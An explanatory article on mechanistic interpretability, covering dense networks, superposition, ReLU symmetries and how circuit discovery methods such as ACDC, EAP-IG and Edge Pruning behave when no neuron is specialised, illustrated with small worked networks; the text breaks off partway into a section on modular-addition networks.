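# Recovering circuits in dense neural networks where no neuron is specialised

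## Circuits, specialised neurons and what makes a network dense

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure gradually changes those numbers until the function does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a sentence. Nobody designs the method the trained network uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out that method from the numbers. Much of the work involves finding circuits, which are parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable computation. This works best when a network has separable parts. In some trained networks, including a few small enough to print on a page, nobody has found a way to separate the parts.

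### A network small enough to write out

The basic unit is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results (often with a constant, the bias) and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Here that function is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is "on" for an input when its output is above zero. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and a layer between input and output is a hidden layer. With one hidden layer and no biases, the whole network is

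$$f(x)=A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx),$$

where row $j$ of the matrix $W$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $j$ and column $j$ of $A$ holds its outgoing weights.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and reuses the same weights at each step. Its neurons' outputs after a step form its hidden state, which it carries into the next step. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks from the Alignment Research Center, a research group, includes recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a sequence of two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, that just means the position of the smaller one. The formulas are

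$$h_0=0,\qquad h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t),\qquad \text{scores}=W^{oh}h_2,$$

and the network's answer is the position with the higher score. The trained two-neuron version errs on roughly one input in 13,000. From their analysis of it, ARC's researchers built a version by hand that makes no errors:

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&+1\\+1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix}.$$

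If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the hidden state after the 3 is $(3,0)$. At the next step the two sums are $-3+5=2$ and $3-5=-2$, so the ReLU gives $(2,0)$. The scores are $2$ and $-2$, and the network outputs position 0, the position of the 3. For any pair of inputs, the final hidden state is $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1))$. One neuron measures how far the second number exceeds the first, and the other measures the reverse.

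### What it means to recover a circuit

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the image-recognition network InceptionV1, gives the standard definition of a circuit as a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weights that connect them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and is often just one neuron. For instance, one neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars, and its incoming weights favour windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom. *Zoom In* presents its general claim that networks consist of features and circuits as speculative, but it also describes a demanding test of the neurons that detect curves. The researchers set all the weights for these neurons by hand, using their own understanding of the circuit, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the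 trained ones.

"Recovering" a circuit can mean identifying the neurons and connections that do the job, so that the rest can be removed, or stating the algorithm the network runs and showing how the weights implement it. People tend not to distinguish the two. Circuit discovery algorithms automate the identification. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe reverse engineering as decomposing the network, describing what the components do, and then testing the descriptions. They contrast this with starting from a human concept and looking for the component that matches it. Both approaches need components of some kind, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide into the obvious candidates (neurons, layers, the attention heads of language models).

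ARC's handmade comparator shows that finding the necessary parts of a network is different from explaining how it works. It has ten weights, none of them zero, and both neurons feed both scores. A search for the fewest neurons that still do the task returns both, which reveals nothing about the algorithm. A search over single connections can drop the two $-1$ entries of $W^{oh}$, because the larger of the two hidden values already marks the right position, but listing the remaining eight weights explains no more than listing all ten. Yet the algorithm is simple. It subtracts each number from the other and checks which difference is positive.

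### Four things that "dense" can mean

Researchers call a network dense for several reasons, none of which implies another. In a network with *dense weights*, most connections are far from zero. With *dense activity*, most neurons are on for most inputs. With *dense participation*, removing almost any neuron harms almost every output. Researchers test for dense participation by ablation, replacing a neuron's value with zero, its average, or its value on another input and measuring how much the outputs worsen. A network may also lack *specialised neurons*, which are neurons whose activity or effect can be described by a single role in the task.

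In the comparator each neuron has an obvious role even though neither is dispensable. Set either one to zero at the last step and the scores tie on half of all inputs. A network can also need every neuron and offer a role for none. Take three unrelated quantities $a$, $b$ and $c$ between 0 and 1, and let the task be to copy each one to its own output. Three neurons can do it like this:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+2b+2c),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+b-2c+2),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-2b+c+2),$$

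$$\hat a=\tfrac{1}{9}(h_1+2h_2+2h_3-8),\quad \hat b=\tfrac{1}{9}(2h_1+h_2-2h_3+2),\quad \hat c=\tfrac{1}{9}(2h_1-2h_2+h_3+2).$$

With all three inputs at 1, the hidden layer is $(5,3,3)$ and every output is correctly 1. Zeroing any one hidden neuron makes all three outputs wrong. They become 0.44, −0.11 and −0.11 without the first neuron; 0.33, 0.67 and 1.67 without the second; and 0.33, 1.67 and 0.67 without the third. The neurons' roles are also hard to describe. Suppose $a$ records whether a text is in French, $b$ whether it mentions a dog and $c$ how long it is. No description of the second neuron in those terms improves on its formula.

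| | Two-neuron comparator | Three-neuron copier |
|---|---|---|
| Dense weights | yes | yes |
| Dense activity | no: at most one neuron is on at the last step | yes: all three are on, except at three corner points |
| Dense participation | yes | yes |
| Specialised neurons | both | none |

The copier also has a one-line algorithm, but it is a somewhat unfair example. Its biases keep the sums from going negative, so the ReLUs pass them through unchanged and the whole network is linear. In trained networks, the ReLUs do set some sums to zero, which causes most of the difficulty.

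Ablating neurons one at a time can overstate how many of them a network needs. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue the ways in which a network with spare neurons can rearrange itself without changing its function. In one of them, two extra neurons have identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so their contributions cancel. Deleting only one of them makes the output wrong, but deleting both leaves it unchanged. Single-neuron ablation would therefore count both as indispensable, even though the pair contributes nothing to the output. A claim that every neuron matters is stronger if neurons have also been removed in groups.

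### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle property and found that the neuron instead responds separately to whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

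The same essay offers an explanation. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer it spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network does not need a separate neuron for cars. Representing more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions, is called superposition. It is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular.

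*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with a small probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and the single stored number is $h=f_1-f_2$. Reading the features back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ is exact unless both are 1, which happens with probability $p^2$. This readout misses a fraction $p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 1% when $p$ is 0.01. The best readout without a nonlinearity misses half the variance, however rare the features are. Sharing a dimension therefore depends on sparse features and on a nonlinear step that removes the interference between them.

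Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues store two features at right angles, one per neuron, and then rotate the arrangement by 45°. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, so there is no superposition. The same is true of the copier above, whose three inputs enter the hidden layer along the directions $(1,2,2)$, $(2,1,-2)$ and $(2,-2,1)$. These directions are mutually perpendicular, but every neuron responds to all three inputs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also distinguishes the two concepts, treating superposition as one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Superposition does not make all neurons polysemantic either. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which introduced the small networks that much of the later theory is based on, a single layer could hold both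 polysemantic and cleanly interpretable neurons.

Researchers do not know how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each of the competing explanations contributes. The answer matters for a dense network because it affects how to look for the features. If they are merely rotated, a better set of axes, with no more axes than neurons, would make them visible. If they are in superposition, no such set exists, and one has to look for more directions than there are dimensions.

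### Which changes leave the function intact

A basis is a set of directions used to describe a layer's activity, and single neurons are only one possible basis. Whether another basis can replace them depends on which values the ReLU lets through.

Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's output. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the derivation. Let $P$ be a matrix that shuffles coordinates, and replace the incoming weights $W$ by $PW$ and the outgoing weights $A$ by $AP^{\top}$. The ReLU treats each coordinate separately, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(PWx)=P\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ and the two shuffles cancel. Positive rescaling also preserves the output. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any $c>0$, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. ARC's researchers used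 this rescaling to tidy the trained comparator before they analysed it. A negative $c$ doesn't work because it changes which inputs turn the neuron on.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) prove in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that whenever no layer is narrower than the input, a non-negligible share of all weight settings has no symmetries other than reordering and positive rescaling. Other settings have additional symmetries. For example, if two neurons in consecutive layers are never on for the same input, the weight between them can change a little without affecting the output.

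A general rotation does not pass through a ReLU. If the copier has no biases and receives the input $(0,0,1)$, the three sums are $2$, $-2$ and $1$, and the ReLU turns the $-2$ into 0. The matching readout then returns 0.44, 0.22 and 0.56 instead of 0, 0 and 1. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that the only invertible matrices one can move from one side of a ReLU layer to the other are combinations of reordering and positive rescaling. In a small image classifier, they also transformed the input to one ReLU layer, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers. A random reordering with rescaling reduced accuracy far less than a random rotation did.

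This still leaves room for a change of basis after the ReLU. For any invertible matrix $R$, $A\,h=(AR^{-1})(Rh)$, so we can describe the hidden activity $h$ along new directions and adjust the outgoing weights to match without changing the function. But the new directions are not neurons, because the ReLU still acts on the old neurons one at a time. An explanation in rotated coordinates therefore has to show how the neurons produce those coordinates, and has to do so again at every layer. The exception is a set of inputs that share an activation pattern, meaning that the same neurons are on for all of them. On such a set, called a linear region, the network is a linear function and all bases are equally good. The copier, with its biases, always stays in one linear region, which is why its rotation is so easy to undo.

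Godfrey and colleagues speculate that the neuron basis is special in a way that justifies the common practice of studying neurons one by one. They found that rotating the basis in a standard image network with ReLUs lowered the share of units that matched a human concept, but rotation had no such effect in networks without an activation function at that point. This is decent evidence that ReLUs make single neurons more meaningful on average, though the neurons in a particular network may still have no separate meanings.

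Activity alone, in any basis, can be misleading about what a network computes. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron networks on XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), then added spare neurons in ways that left the function unchanged. For each network, they measured how similar the hidden responses to each pair of inputs were, then compared these similarities across networks. The similarities could be almost uncorrelated between networks computing the same function, and nearly the same between networks computing different functions. Under certain conditions, choosing the version with the smallest weights removes much of this ambiguity. Otherwise, a pattern in the activity is only suggestive and needs to be checked by examining the weights or intervening on the network.

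A single rotation reveals how the copier works because the copier is linear, and how the comparator works because it has only two neurons. ARC's larger network for the same second-largest task has 16 neurons and 432 weights. ARC's researchers have found clear roles for five of the neurons, and most of the other eleven are densely connected. A list of parts will not explain a network like that, but a good set of directions in activation space might, or a rule that covers many neurons at once, or, as ARC proposes, a calculation from the weights that predicts how often the network is right. Each of these lacks something that a circuit was supposed to provide, which leaves open what should count as an explanation when no part of a network can be separated from the rest.

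## How circuit discovery algorithms search, and what they return when every neuron matters

A circuit discovery algorithm takes a trained network and a behaviour, and searches for a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own. Most published algorithms work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which are ordinary layers of neurons. Each component reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it, so every component connects directly to all later ones. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers often use as a test case, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. This gives about 32,000 connections if we count each head's three kinds of input separately. Nobody can test every subset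 of these connections, so the algorithms take shortcuts that rely on a small subset being enough to reproduce the behaviour.

### ACDC: removing one connection at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) has the simplest procedure. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced it to automate work that researchers had been doing by hand. The user first represents the network as a graph, whose nodes can be attention heads and MLP blocks or, at a finer grain, single neurons, and whose edges are the connections between them.

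The user also supplies two sets of prompts. One set brings out the behaviour, for example "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small continues with a number above 17. In the other, "corrupted" set, the start year ends in 01, so the prompt no longer rules out low numbers. To ablate an edge, ACDC replaces the value the edge carries with the value it would carry on a corrupted prompt. The receiving component still gets a realistic input, but without the information the task depends on.

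The metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the next-word predictions of the full network $G$ with those of the reduced network $H$. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with $H=G$ and arrange the nodes from output to input.
2. At each node, remove one incoming edge and recompute the divergence.
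3. If $D(G\|H_{\text{new}})-D(G\|H)<\tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold chosen by the user, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Stop after visiting every edge once, and return what is left.

On the war-dates task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand. But the circuit it returns depends heavily on the threshold. For a small model that completes Python documentation, Conmy and colleagues report a circuit of 258 of the model's 1,377 edges at a threshold of 0.005, and one of 34 edges at 0.095. Unlike the full model, the 34-edge circuit on average scored a wrong variable name above the right one.

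The type of ablation matters just as much. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two transformers made with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into transformer weights, so the right circuit is known in advance. On their scale, 1 is perfect recovery and 0.5 is guessing. ACDC scored 1 on both transformers when it replaced values with zero, but only 0.68 and 0.20 when it used values from other inputs. They also tested it on the indirect-object task (continuing "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bottle of milk to" with "John"), comparing its results with a circuit that researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 Small. There, ACDC did better with values from other inputs, scoring 0.87, than with zeros, scoring 0.54.

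ACDC doesn't require the user to specify the circuit's size, but it still implicitly assumes sparsity, because its threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. This is harmless if most edges do nothing, but if every edge does a little, the damage from many removals adds up.

### EAP-IG: scoring all the connections at once

ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests, which becomes impractical for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes when a value inside the network changes slightly. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the clean prompt $s$, and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt $s'$. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

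$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(s),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. This is the change in loss one would expect from corrupting the edge if the loss were a straight line. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score the whole network.

The loss is seldom a straight line. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that an edge can have a gradient of zero on the clean prompt and still matter a great deal. If the loss is the KL divergence from the network's own output, the problem affects every edge at once, because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean prompt and all the gradients vanish. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

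$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(s'+\tfrac{k}{m}(s-s')\right).$$

The blending takes place in the numerical vectors that represent the words, and $m=5$ steps were enough.

After scoring the edges, Hanna and colleagues add them to the circuit greedily in order of absolute score. They build circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges (2,000 if none of those works) and delete components left with no inputs or no outputs. They then measure faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces what the network does, as $(p-b')/(b-b')$, where $p$ is the circuit's performance and $b$ and $b'$ are the full network's performance on clean and corrupted prompts. They aimed for a circuit with 1–2% of the network's edges and at least 85% of its performance.

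Sparsity is therefore part of the stopping rule. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) applied EAP-IG to many stages of a model's training. It searched for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance, with an initial range that ended at 5% of the edges. These settings are sensible if circuits are small, but if a network needs 60% of its edges, its circuit lies outside that initial range.

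### Learned masks: choosing the size in advance

Both of these methods judge edges largely one at a time. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, criticise them for neglecting how edges interact, and treat the choice of edges as a single optimisation problem. They want the circuit $C$ that minimises the divergence from the full network, subject to

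$$1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ \ge\ c,$$

where $|C|$ and $|G|$ are the numbers of edges and $c$ is the required sparsity. With $c=0.98$, the circuit may keep at most 2% of the edges.

Edge Pruning, a method from Bhaskar and colleagues, freezes the network's weights and gives each edge a mask $z$ between 0 and 1. The edge carries $z\,y+(1-z)\,\tilde y$, a mixture of its clean value $y$ and its corrupted value $\tilde y$. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together. The masks are drawn from a distribution that favours exactly 0 and 1, and a penalty pushes sparsity towards a target that rises during training. At the end, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1, typically with a cutoff at 0.5. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting the final target above 100% sparsity, because runs tend to end slightly below the target.

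On a version of the indirect-object task with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit that was as faithful as the next-best method's and had 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, it found circuits that matched the full model on a logic task with about 0.04% of the edges. These results are strong evidence that some behaviours of large models have small circuits. The evidence comes from how well the circuits perform, because a user who asks for 0.04% of the edges will get a circuit of about that size from any network.

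A search can also penalise a circuit's size instead of fixing it. The pruning method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) learns a mask that minimises the task loss plus a penalty for every node kept, and it finds much smaller circuits than pruning by gradient scores does. But learned masks are flexible enough that they can find circuits that don't exist. Conmy and colleagues ran the search methods on a network whose weights they had shuffled so that it could no longer do its task. Subnetwork Probing, an earlier mask-learning method, could still partly reproduce the original network's outputs, so it is somewhat prone to this error.

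### One hundred equal neurons

A made-up network shows what happens when a computation has no small core. Its output is the mean of 100 neuron contributions,

$$y=\tfrac{1}{100}(c_1+c_2+\dots+c_{100}),$$

and every contribution is 1, so the output is 1. Ablation sets a neuron to zero, the metric is the squared error, and the search follows ACDC's rule: visit each neuron once and drop it if the error rises by less than $\tau$.

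After $k$ removals the output is $1-k/100$ and the error is $k^2/10{,}000$. The next removal therefore adds

$$\frac{(k+1)^2-k^2}{10{,}000}=\frac{2k+1}{10{,}000}.$$

The first removal adds 0.0001, the fifth 0.0009 and the sixth 0.0011. With a threshold of 0.001, the search therefore removes five neurons and keeps the other 95.

| Threshold | Neurons dropped | Remaining output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
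| 0.001 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.02, the search removes all 100 neurons. Even the last removal adds only 0.0199 to the error, so every step stays below the threshold, although the final error is 50 times the threshold. The threshold alone determines how many neurons remain in the circuit, but which ones remain depends on the search order, because the search removes the first neurons it visits. If the threshold allows five removals, the order selects one of about 75 million possible sets of five to remove. With a threshold of 0.01, running the search backwards returns the 50 neurons that the forward search removed.

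Limiting the total error would prevent the collapse. The same three thresholds would then allow 3, 9 and 14 removals. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five language models and describe the rule as a limit on total error in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. But the circuits they used to choose their thresholds ended with divergences of 0.24 to 0.50, at least 150 times the thresholds, so their software evidently limits the increase at each step. Increases that each pass the test clearly do add up in real models.

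The other methods do no better on the 100 neurons. Plain EAP gives every neuron a score of zero, because the squared error is at its minimum at the clean input. If the contributions grow in proportion to the input, EAP-IG with five steps gives every neuron a score of 0.008. These scores correctly show that all the neurons matter equally, but they can't be used to rank them, and a circuit with 85% of the output needs 85 neurons. A learned mask with a fixed penalty for each neuron it keeps has the same optimum as the table, so penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02 remove 5, 50 and 100 neurons. A mask required to be 98% sparse keeps two neurons and gives an output of 0.02.

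Replacing each neuron with its average value, known as mean ablation, changes the outcome in a way that depends on how the contributions vary:

- *If every contribution is always 1*, the average is also 1. Ablation has no effect, and any positive threshold removes all 100 neurons at no cost. In one sense this is right, because none of them carries information about the input, but the circuit is empty.
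- *If the contributions vary together*, all being 0 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half, each ablated neuron is off by 1 on every input. The average error after $k$ removals is again $k^2/10{,}000$, and the table stays the same.
- *If each contribution is 0 or 2 independently of the others*, the deviations partly average out. Every removal adds exactly 0.0001, however many came before. Any threshold above 0.0001 removes everything, any lower one removes nothing, and the order makes no difference.

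Replacing a neuron's value with its value on another randomly chosen input, ACDC's usual choice, does more damage than replacing it with its average. When the neurons' contributions vary together, the damage from every removal doubles, so the search removes 2, 25 and 50 neurons at the three thresholds. The network is the same in all these cases, but its "circuit" ranges from zero to 100 neurons.

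### Neurons that cancel and neurons that back each other up

Now add a cancelling pair, as in the previous section: one neuron adds 0.1 to the output and the other subtracts 0.1. With a threshold of 0.001 and zero ablation, there are three possible results:

- *The search visits the pair first.* Removing either neuron moves the output by 0.1 and raises the error by 0.01, so both stay.
- *It visits the pair last, the negative neuron first.* Five ordinary neurons have already gone and the output is 0.95. Dropping the negative neuron moves it to 1.05, which is equally far from 1, so the error doesn't change. Dropping the positive neuron moves it back to 0.95, again without changing the error. Both go.
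- *It visits the pair last, the positive neuron first.* Dropping the positive neuron would lower the output to 0.85, so it stays. Dropping the negative one is free, so that one goes.

From the third circuit alone, a reader would think that an important neuron pushes the output up, when the full network cancels that neuron's effect exactly. Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small, which has "negative" heads that work against the right answer on the indirect-object task. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered these heads only at very low thresholds. One such run kept 443 edges and included several heads that the earlier manual study had not reported.

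Redundant neurons cause the opposite error. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, then $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)$ is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. When both are 1, removing either one has no effect. ACDC drops whichever it visits first, and the other then becomes essential. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer containing this gate, and ACDC recovered only one of its two inputs.

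*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) says that OR gates cause discovered circuits to leave out key mechanisms and to change from one search to the next. It proposes testing edges in both directions. "Noising" corrupts one edge in a clean run, and "denoising" restores one edge in a corrupted run. Restoring either input of an OR gate switches the output on, so denoising detects both inputs. An AND gate needs both inputs, so noising detects them but denoising does not. The paper also defines ADDER gates, in which the inputs' effects add up. The 100-neuron network is in effect one ADDER gate, so testing in both directions would show that every neuron contributes but would not make the circuit smaller.

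### How many circuits fit the same network

These examples are artificial, but researchers have also counted circuits in trained networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuits non-unique if two different ones both match the full network's performance within a set tolerance, and *strongly* non-unique if the two also overlap very little. Overlap is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

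Two accurate circuits can have almost no neurons in common only if the network is redundant. When every neuron contributes, accurate circuits tend to overlap more. In the 100-neuron network, a circuit with 85% of the output contains 85 neurons, so any two such circuits share at least 70 neurons and have an overlap of 0.7 or more.

The most thorough count comes from Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits made no errors. On average, they found 535.8 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activity. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of one network, most of them incompatible with one another.

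When the experiment was repeated with wider hidden layers, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one explanation. These figures are too low, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the components. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

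The standard is fairly loose, because a circuit passes if it gives the right answer on every input, even if its raw output differs from the network's. A stricter test would presumably eliminate many of the 85. The networks also had more neurons than XOR requires. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell between one gate and four, then did not change significantly. This is mildly encouraging for dense networks, since a network that has to use all its neurons has less room for alternative explanations. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not solve the problem of multiple explanations, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

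Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. They used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a copying task in which the model should produce D after a sequence like A B C D … A B C. Only the words changed. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, added a control group that mixed the bands, and ran ACDC on three samples from each. This gave 75 circuits across the five models. The average share of edges kept ranged from 2.8% in the largest model to 30.9% in the smallest.

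Circuits from different bands had different edges, and in the four larger models those for rare words were slightly bigger. To test whether the models copy rare words with special machinery, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the other bands' words. Edges that seemed specific to one band helped on all of them, and a core that most bands shared was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They call this "phantom specialization", a difference in structure with no matching difference in function. They attribute this to the greedy search having to pick from many individually dispensable edges, with small changes in the prompts affecting which ones it picks.

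The way researchers usually evaluate circuits can make a circuit look nearly perfect when most of its performance comes from connections outside it. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the algorithm had removed. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The shared core is encouraging because repeated runs can separate stable edges from arbitrary ones, at least on a task as simple as copying. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is less encouraging. It varied the analyst's choices, including the type of ablation, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. The resulting circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 against 0.42. But agreement between their functions was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is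 chance and 1 is full agreement), and the paper explicitly rejects the idea that the search finds one mechanism in different forms. The two results may be compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, whereas changing the ablation or metric changes what the search measures, as it did with the 100 neurons.

### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the instability with a vote. Their procedure takes any circuit discovery algorithm and runs it on 1,000 random subsets of the example inputs, made by deleting each example with probability $p$. If a component appears in more than a share $v$ of the resulting circuits, it is certified in. If it is absent from more than that share, it is certified out. In between, the procedure abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit. With 99.9%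 confidence, the certified decisions would stay the same after any

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-v)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of examples.

With the default settings for image models, $p=0.6$ and $v=0.95$, this gives $r=1$, a guarantee that covers a change to only one example. Larger guarantees require larger datasets because the procedure has to delete more examples. The largest reported guarantee, $r=59$, requires deleting nearly 99% of the examples in each run. The certified circuits were also smaller. In GPT-2 Small, with EAP-IG as the underlying method, the best circuit shrank from 30% of the edges to 12.9% on the indirect-object task and from 4% to 1% on the war-dates task, both with perfect task accuracy.

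The results for image models need more caution. On ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, and a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. The higher accuracy therefore may not show, as they suggest, that certification removes misleading cues. Because the circuits succeed on many images where the network fails, they also don't describe the network faithfully.

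A circuit can be stable without being unique. Suppose we certify the 100-neuron search at a threshold of 0.01. If the search always visits the neurons in the same order, it drops the same 50 on every subset of the data, and the remaining 50 are certified even though the choice was arbitrary. If it picks a random order each time, every neuron survives in about half the runs, so the procedure abstains on all of them and returns nothing. An empty result is less misleading than an arbitrary circuit, but it doesn't explain how the network produces its output.

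### What a large circuit could mean

If a careful search on a real network keeps most of the neurons, researchers often treat this as a failure of the method, and they have some good reasons. Useless neurons look essential when their effects cancel in pairs, because removing only one of a pair upsets the balance. The prompts may mix several behaviours, each with its own small circuit. Or the neurons may be the wrong units, as with the rotated features in the previous section, and the computation would look sparse in a better basis.

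Alternatively, the search may have worked and the computation may really be spread out. Méloux and colleagues list among the field's basic assumptions that a sparse subset of a network's components explains its behaviour, and they support this with studies showing that many networks can be pruned heavily with little loss. Those studies don't show that every network uses few components for every input. All of GPT-2 Small's attention heads could help to produce a given word. If so, a search restricted to small circuits would mislead, because it would return a sparse circuit even where the network's computation isn't sparse.

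The known ways of making a layer compute more functions than it has neurons work only if each input uses few of those functions. This suggests that a network under pressure to do many things would keep its activity sparse in some sense. But "few" is relative to a very large number of functions, and even a few per cent of them could involve every neuron in the layer.

Comparison with random circuits helps decide between the two readings. In the 100-neuron network, any 50 neurons do exactly as well as the 50 the search selects, so the selection carries no information. But all 75 of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size. That test is easy to pass, because random edges often don't form a working path, but a fully spread-out computation would have failed it.

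The 100 neurons share the work equally, so a search that keeps nearly all of them describes the network accurately. But the direction in activation space that weights all 100 neurons equally gives a much shorter description. The position along that direction completely determines the output, and the 99 directions perpendicular to it have no effect. The search can't find this direction because it only considers subsets of neurons.

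## A change of basis found by hand: networks that add numbers modulo a prime

The 100 equal neurons were a made-up example, but researchers have also found directions that describe many neurons at once in trained networks. The standard example is a network that adds numbers modulo a prime $p$, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. Modulo 7, $5+4=2$. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with $p=113$. The network has four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and it outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It fitted those pairs early on but got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump known as grokking.

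Single neurons in this network look uninformative because nearly every input number raises or lowers the activity of nearly every neuron, and the numbers that affect a neuron in the same way have no obvious connection. For example, one neuron's activity follows a wave that rises and falls 42 times as an input goes from 0 to 112. Such a wave can have almost the same height at 0, 35, 70 and 78, and a very different height at 1.

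### Rewriting the weights as waves

The pattern appears after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The network's first matrix, the embedding, stores 128 weights for each input number. Take one of these weights and follow it across all 113 inputs, and the result is a list $v_0,\dots,v_{112}$. Any such list can be written exactly as

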